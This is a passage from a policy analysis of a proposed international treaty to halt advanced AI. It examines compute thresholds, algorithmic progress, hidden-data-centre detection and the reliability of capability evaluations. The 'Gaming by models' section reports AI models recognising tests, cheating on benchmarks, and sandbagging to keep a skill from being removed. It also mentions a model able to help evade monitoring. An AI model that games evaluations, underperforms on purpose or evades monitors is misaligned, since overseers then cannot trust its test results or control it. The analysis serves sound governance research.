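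The formula also assumes that *g* is the same for large and small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. Most of the gains it measured came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes helped large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade could have been only about twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware. At 10²³ FLOP, the gain was a factor of about 2.2 a year, though this is extrapolated from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If this is right, a treaty that stopped developers from scaling up would also slow the erosion, because part of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas at a larger scale.

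### Capability gains outside pre-training

Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The MIRI draft counts this as training, but a modest amount can improve a model as much as a lot of pre-training. According to one estimate collected by Epoch AI, training early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering improved their results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match an older kind of run at 10²⁵, at least on those benchmarks. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for such gains, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

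Distillation can reduce training compute even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using models that exist when it starts, so many teachers would remain available, and a student trained with less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

A threshold on training compute also fails to count what a developer gains by giving a finished model more time on each problem. Barnett thinks governments may therefore have to monitor how people run models, although if the dangerous uses took enough compute, they would be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watched. That safeguard would weaken as algorithms improved. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5 times a year, the same work would fit on a cluster about one-sixteenth the size after three years. Even without that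 progress, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

### Why lowering the threshold is only a partial remedy

Whoever has the legal power to lower the threshold could do so as methods improved. This would work reasonably well for developers who declare their runs and admit inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. As the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first. They expect the other two tasks to become more expensive but remain feasible, partly because so few factories can make advanced chips.

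Satellite images can reveal data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s because of their cooling equipment. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. The evidence for this limit is a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

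But 10,000 H100s is already a lot of compute. With each chip at a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 40% utilisation, such a site performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second:

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 250,000 seconds, or about three days

So the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect could reach MIRI's limit in a few days. A smaller site would take longer, but algorithmic progress shortens the wait. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling equipment looks like that of any commercial building. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need eight years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same capability fell at the rates in the table, two years later the chips would need about 11 months at *g* = 3, 12 weeks at 6, 11 days at 16 and less than a day at 60.

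Other detection methods have similar limits. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the scale of the container. Electricity records would not single out the container either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Sales records are more useful, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They cannot rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

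The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, Scher and colleagues expect the cluster size that requires monitoring to shrink threefold each year. Their draft sets the limit at 16 H100s, so it would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. Eventually the limit would be low enough to include consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure that monitoring these would be possible, and they do not think it should be done.

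Someone could also spread one training run over many small clusters, each within the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data transfer patterns such a run would produce, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the second measure. Lowering the threshold thus burdens developers who already comply the most, and each reduction covers more harmless models.

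### Restricting the research

The MIRI draft therefore also tries to hold *g* down by restricting research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see three dangers in leaving research alone. Steady progress would erode the threshold each year. A single discovery could yield about two years of progress at once, as the transformer did when it cut compute requirements by a factor of about 7. And a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

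The list of approved techniques applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, so MIRI's plan also depends on secret research after the treaty starts not making 10²² FLOP enough for superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence would take slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty starts, so that the ban only just prevents it. A hundredfold improvement would bring it below the monitored threshold. That would take about four years at *g* = 3 and 20 months at *g* = 16. For the treaty to last 20 years, *g* would have to stay below about 1.26, since 1.26²⁰ is roughly 100. In doublings per year, this is about a fifth of the pace that Ho and colleagues measured. The true margin may be much larger, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and slowing research somewhat could not be relied on to achieve that.

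The two restrictions may reinforce each other. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas looked good in small experiments but disappointed in large ones. If nobody could run large experiments, it would be harder to tell which ideas worked. Limiting large experiments would do less to slow improvements in data, which Ho suspects have produced most of the recent progress. Developers may be able to improve their data a great deal without large training runs.

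Unlike the FLOP limit, the draft's research restrictions would require many judgments by the agency's staff. They cover research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and are meant to exempt safe, specialised applications. But a more efficient way to train a medical model may work equally well for a general one. When researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, their paper was mainly about machine translation, and an official could easily have taken it for a specialised application. Staff would also have to decide when a modified technique becomes a new one. They would have to make similar decisions about data, because the draft's definition of methods includes preparing and generating it. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power covers the boundaries of restricted research as well as the thresholds.

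Staff would then need to detect violations. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. Others might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme. Barnett is more cautious, warning that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government with nothing to hide might still refuse to open its classified programmes to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans on the falling threshold to future work. The draft is probably right that a compute limit cannot last for decades without some control on research, but there is little evidence that the control would be strong enough.

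It would be weaker still if AI systems could do the research themselves. Rules for a few thousand researchers would then miss much of the work, and progress might speed up even with no new hardware. In Tadepalli's simulations, which hold hardware and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of cases. He cautions against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which might slow progress. But if *g* rose from year to year, every figure in the table above would be too optimistic. Governments would also have to control what people did with existing models, including on clusters of a few chips.

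## Fixed evaluation scores as triggers, and tests that go stale or are gamed

A treaty could avoid much of this erosion by using an evaluation score as its trigger. A test measures what a model can do, however little compute went into training it, so better training methods would not loosen the limit. But nobody can test a model until it exists.

Experts were also unsure about numerical triggers. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether thresholds should take the form of numbers or ranges, 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement in the survey. Opinions on using capability thresholds to decide when to pause development varied almost as widely as opinions on compute thresholds.

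### What the treaty would have to fix

For a score to work as a bright-line trigger, negotiators would have to settle six things in advance:

- the task set, meaning the problems in the test
- the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around the model
- the elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers try to bring out the model's best performance
- the number of attempts
- the scoring rule, which turns those attempts into one number
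- the pass mark, the score at which the treaty's consequence follows

If they leave any of these open, the staff or the developer will have to choose, and the choice can decide the result.

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a fixed score triggers restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with scores on several security benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym. A treaty that restricted models scoring 50% or higher would restrict Astra if it used ExploitBench but not if it used ExploitGym.

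The harness can matter nearly as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. If the pass mark were 80%, the choice of harness would decide whether the treaty restricted Astra.

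Such a difference is easy to overlook. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI looked for those settings because the low score puzzled it, and a company that sells models has good reason to want a higher score. If a higher score could bring a restriction under a treaty, the company would have no reason to tell the agency which settings its model needed.

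The harness that brings out more ability seems the better choice for a trigger meant to catch dangerous models, since anyone misusing the model could use it too. But the developer designs the features such a harness relies on, so the agency would depend on the company it was testing.

Elicitation raises a similar problem, because testers have to cap how much computation a model can use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. AISI had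 found earlier that each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so testers have no obvious place to set it.

AISI still uses the lower token cap to track progress over time, though *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The lower cap is reasonable for measuring a trend but not for detecting danger. A cap fixed in a treaty would understate capabilities more as models advance, since AISI finds that newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens. Simply requiring more reasoning would not solve the problem either, because it can lower scores. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort, compared with 35.2% with no reasoning.

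Scores on The Last Ones, an AISI test, depend heavily on the scoring rule. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Its score is 30% if the rule counts completed attacks, 69% if it counts steps, and 100% if one success in ten attempts is enough. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished, so it would score 0%, 50% and 0% under the same rules.

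Each of these rules can be defended. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps may still not control the network, which favours counting completed attacks. But that count stays at zero until a model can complete every step, so it gives little warning. Some researchers, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that apparently sudden jumps in ability come mostly from such all-or-nothing scoring. The right number of attempts depends on whether an attacker could keep trying after a failure. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), but this matters much less if the first failure alerts the defenders.

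The scoring rule also has to cover cheating. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
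|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a treaty had set the threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the rule on cheating would have determined whether the treaty restricted Sol. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but a trigger based on a fixed score would not let the agency set aside the score and rely on other evidence.

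### How many attempts settle the matter

Even if the treaty fixes all six parts, chance still affects the result. Suppose it restricts any model that completes The Last Ones at least half the time. Testers can observe only a sample of attempts, from which they have to estimate the model's true completion rate. If the model completes a share *p* of *n* attempts, a common 95% interval for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

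[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed 6 of 10. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, AISI's harder successor test. The table adds an invented result with a larger sample.

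| Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Does it settle a 50% pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | No |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | No |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | Yes |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 50.2% to 69% | Barely |

Neither version of Mythos Preview is clearly above or below the pass mark. The difference between 3 and 6 completions could be luck, although the newer version also finished a second AISI test that the older one could not. AISI says the samples in its work on token budgets were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

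The treaty would also have to specify whether to restrict a model when the interval includes 50%. If it restricts a model only when the whole interval is above 50%, a model must complete at least 9 of 10 attempts to be restricted. If it clears a model only when the whole interval is below 50%, a model can complete at most 1 and still be cleared. A model that completes 2 to 8 would be cleared under the first rule and restricted under the second. With 100 attempts, this disputed range narrows to between 41 and 59.

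Running a test more times can be cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. At that price, sampling error is probably the easiest problem in this section to fix. But extra runs only measure the model's performance on that test more precisely, and they would repeat any fault in the test.

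### How tests go stale

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared it saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% and says it also reached the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench can measure.

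Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, had failed every time. No model in between scored 20% or 50%, so a council waiting for the score to approach a pass mark would have had no warning.

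Leaked questions can spoil a test before models become good enough to saturate it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers an answer scores higher than its ability warrants, which would cause a false alarm if a treaty used the score as a trigger.

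Faulty questions can instead keep a trigger from firing when it should. The same audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had automatic checks that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a very capable model that had not seen the answers might never reach a pass mark of 90%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from slightly different tests, though a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to the corrections.

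A fault can also make a test too easy. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Sol's failure suggests that the error did not make the test trivial. But a developer restricted because of such a run would have good grounds to contest the restriction, and somebody would then have to judge whether the error had changed the result. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version, but scores on that version will not be directly comparable with the old ones. A treaty that named the original test would therefore need an amendment or staff with the authority to substitute the new one.

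### When a pass mark no longer marks danger

A trigger can still work after its test is saturated, because it only has to separate models that reach the pass mark from those that don't. If being able to complete The Last Ones made a model too dangerous to release, the treaty should restrict every model that could complete it, even if that meant every new model. Saturation is a problem for other purposes, such as ranking the strongest models or setting a second, higher pass mark.

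A pass mark becomes outdated when the relationship between the score and the harm changes, even if the test still separates models well. The Last Ones has no active defenders and little defensive software. If companies improved their security, a model that could complete the test would threaten fewer of them, and the trigger would produce more false alarms. If criminals developed better tools for using models, a model that scored just below the mark could become dangerous, and the trigger would miss it.

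How much harm a restriction prevents also depends on what other models are available. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If they do, restricting another model with the same score would prevent much less harm, even though the score would still measure hacking ability correctly.

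Other benchmarks measure little that is relevant to danger. ARC-AGI-3 separated models very clearly for several months, but skill at unfamiliar puzzle games does not make a model dangerous in any obvious way. Zero Energy is much closer to a real threat, but it still differs from one in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. The simulated company also kept all its systems on its own premises, whereas most real organisations rely on cloud services.

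The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Haigh did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK companies' networks on their own. This judgment is useful to someone deciding whether to restrict a model, but nobody could use it to justify a pass mark of 50% completion on Zero Energy rather than 20%.

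### Gaming by developers

Once a score has legal consequences, developers will have a reason to influence it. In their survey, Schuett and colleagues asked about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers who train towards a benchmark today usually want a higher score. A treaty that penalised high scores would instead reward them for making a model that served customers well but did badly on the test. Heim and Koessler warned of this possibility.

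Private-sector respondents to the survey were less worried than other respondents about the quality of tests. Their average rating was 0.67, against 1.46 for the others, on whether the limitations of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. They may know the tests better, and they may also prefer thresholds that depend on tests their own companies run.

A developer could also choose which version of a model to submit. According to Epoch AI, part of a dispute about Mythos Preview's hacking ability arose because there were two versions. Some critics had looked at results for the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave outside partners a later version that was much stronger. Nothing here suggests an attempt to mislead, and models normally improve during development. But if a treaty required only one test per model, a developer could submit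 an early version and keep training. AISI notes that large improvements can come without a new model release, so the treaty would have to define how much a model can change before it needs another test.

Repeated testing also lets a developer benefit from luck, without technical skill or any change to the model. Suppose a model's true completion rate is 60%, and the treaty restricts any model that completes at least 5 of 10 attempts. The model will fall below that mark by chance about 17% of the time. If the developer can run three such tests in private and report only the lowest result, it has a 42% chance of getting one below the mark. With ten tests, the chance is 84%.

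### Gaming by models

Models can themselves distort the results, especially if they can tell they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It may cheat, which usually raises its score, or deliberately underperform, which lowers it. Underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, is the more serious problem for a treaty that restricts high-scoring models. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that several models did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove that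 skill. The situation was artificial and the models are now old, but the rule they read about was much like a treaty rule that restricts models above a set score.

An absence of suspicious behaviour would not prove much either. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

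All this weakens Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a dangerous-capability test, it is probably safe in that respect. The argument holds only if the model did its best and the testers gave it enough resources. No model that AISI tested has completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview would have scored zero on a test capped at 10 million tokens, even without any deception by Anthropic or the model.

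### Secret tests, agency testing and multiple tests

An agency could keep its questions secret to prevent developers from training on the exact questions, and replace them regularly to limit the damage from a leak. But the surveyed experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify a threshold, and secrecy makes that difficult. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. The agency could publish old questions after retiring them, but by then any faults might already have led to a wrong restriction.

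Each new set of questions also has to be as difficult as the last one. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and a new set is five points harder. A model that would have scored 72% on the old set gets 67% and is not restricted, though it is just as capable. Examination boards often deal with this by repeating some old questions in each new paper, but in an AI test the repeated questions would be the most likely to leak.

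Human performance is only a rough guide to difficulty. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and estimated the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. A task's difficulty can also differ between people and models. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Staff would therefore have to judge whether two sets of questions were equivalent, and by choosing the questions they could in effect change the pass mark without a council vote.

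The agency could also run the tests itself, which would stop developers from reporting only their luckiest result. If staff could choose which version to test and retest after updates, developers would have less to gain from submitting an early version. Agency testing would also reduce conflicts of interest. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to approve its report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

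Agency staff would then have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced stronger results. A Director-General who wanted to restrict a model could pay for more elicitation until it crossed the pass mark, while one who wanted to avoid a dispute could stop early, and both could truthfully say they had applied the treaty's test.

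AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving as it gets more tokens. A treaty could use a stopping rule like this instead of a fixed cap, which would leave fewer decisions to the staff. The rule would work better for some subjects than others. On HealthBench, a health benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. On multi-step cyberattacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau, so testers following the rule might never stop.

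The treaty could also require several tests. As an invented example, suppose there are three, and each catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the treaty combines them:

| Restrict a model if it crosses the pass mark on… | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only test | 80% | 10% |
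| Any of three tests | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of three tests reduces both false positives and false negatives, whereas changing the pass mark on a single test cannot reduce both. It also makes a fault in any one test matter less. The trigger would still be automatic, because the treaty could set this rule in advance.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises one test may well recognise all three, and a token cap that is too low will depress every score. If a model deliberately underperformed on all of them, three tests would be no better than one. Tests with very different methods would be less likely to fail together, but their results would also differ more often for legitimate reasons. If the treaty then let staff weigh the results against other evidence, the trigger would become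 a capability finding. Even a strict rule of two out of three would need one agreed score from each test, and METR had three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single test.

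## How staff would judge what a system can do

If a treaty relied on capability findings, the agency's staff would have to judge what a system can do from imperfect tests and expert opinions. Developers and government institutes already make similar judgments before many major releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels of danger in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

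### From access to a written conclusion

Staff first need access to the model, preferably including a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Without that version, they have to guess what the model would have answered if it had not refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's results on four tests of whether it could help a novice produce a known biological threat. Each test has an indicative pass mark, a score that suggests a dangerous capability but does not prove it.

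| Test | Indicative pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and declined to answer another 16 fully. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct to get an upper bound. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra passes under either method but is well below the pass mark on its raw score.

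Astra therefore passed three of the four tests by OpenAI's count. But OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave one pass out of two. As a precaution, OpenAI still treated Astra as High, and said laboratory studies might later change this.

After the tests, staff can ask specialists to play the attacker, which is known as expert red-teaming. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours it had built a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and 12 hours later the adapted attack worked on the public version too.

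Staff could also run a human-uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they measure the model's effect on people directly. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers start from a hypothetical trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, then design practical tests as close to it as possible. Righetti suggests starting there because a clear result would persuade almost anyone.

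The developer's own safety argument is another source of evidence. OpenAI's procedure calls for a report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, evidence that they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The public gets only a summary because the details could help attackers. Agency staff would need the full report, and they would have to keep its argument separate from the finding on what the model can do. Safeguards limit what customers can do with a model, but someone who stole a copy might be able to remove them.

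Comparison with earlier systems can save much of this work. For example, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model does not advance the frontier set by the company's more capable models. A regulator could reasonably spend less time on such a model. But comparisons can give different results on different tests. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded on one virology test, about the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on a second, and a lower score than Sol on a third. Comparisons also carry over any mistake in the earlier judgment. If staff cleared each model because it was only slightly more capable than the last, they could eventually clear a dangerous one without ever having judged that level of capability acceptable.

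Finally, staff would write a conclusion stating how confident they are and what they did not test. The UK AI Security Institute's assessment of Astra, which OpenAI summarises, is a good example of reporting what was not tested. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but said it had not directly tested whether Astra does so. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

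Staff would find it harder to say how confident they are. OpenAI and Anthropic use phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "much less clear judgment" without giving probabilities. A council could not tell from "cannot rule out" whether the staff had 2% or 40% in mind, and those figures might justify different measures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, attaches numbers to its terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An AI agency could do the same, although the numbers would be no more reliable than the judgments they were based on.

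### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems are those whose defenders have added protections beyond the basic ones.

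On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this level for Astra. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Even so, OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said Astra met the threshold.

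The two announcements required different evidence. Ruling out a capability takes strong evidence, so a few days of worrying results were enough to stop OpenAI from doing so. Saying that Astra met the threshold required evidence that it actually had the capability. An agency could use both standards, with the weaker one justifying temporary precautions and the stronger one a lasting restriction, because milder measures need less certainty, as the earlier calculation showed. But "cannot rule out" is such a low standard that staff who wanted to could apply it to almost any new model, so a treaty would need a time limit on the precautions.

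Between the two announcements, OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra had earned its perfect score on ExploitBench by exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. OpenAI's experts also saw Astra turn zero-days into working attacks on the browser and on an operating system.

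*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI worked with, reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one case Astra took over part of a browser, but the testers had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to break through.

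The two sets of results may not conflict. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. They may also have meant different things by "hardened". But OpenAI's definition requires success against many hardened systems, and the expert-led attacks OpenAI describes were on one browser and one operating system. Concluding from these that Astra could succeed against many systems was a judgment, though probably a sound one, given how different the two targets were and how well Astra did elsewhere. If a treaty used the same definition, a developer could cite Irregular's findings to argue that its model fell short, and staff would have to explain why they gave more weight to the other evidence.

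### Anthropic's judgment on novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

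These statements are compatible, because the CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. A model could save such a team months of work and still not replace its best scientists. But whether a treaty would cover a given model depends heavily on the threshold's wording. A treaty that restricted models offering "significant help to well-resourced attackers" would cover Mythos 5, on Anthropic's account, while one that used the CB-2 wording would not.

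Anthropic's release decision reflected the doubt, though its finding did not. It released Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. A treaty with one consequence above the threshold and none below it would not allow this kind of intermediate response.

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable yet. Much of the evidence came from a few human experts, who judged whether the model's ideas and advice were as good as a specialist's.

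OpenAI relied more on tests for its own finding about novel biological threats, and concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. Astra missed the indicative pass mark on all four tests. In predicting how mutations change a protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. But OpenAI says that marks were difficult to set for three of the tests, and that it set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so expert judgment was used before the tests instead of after them. The tests are also only proxies, since one uses viruses that infect bacteria and another uses a human protein that is not itself a threat.

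### What a randomised trial could and could not show

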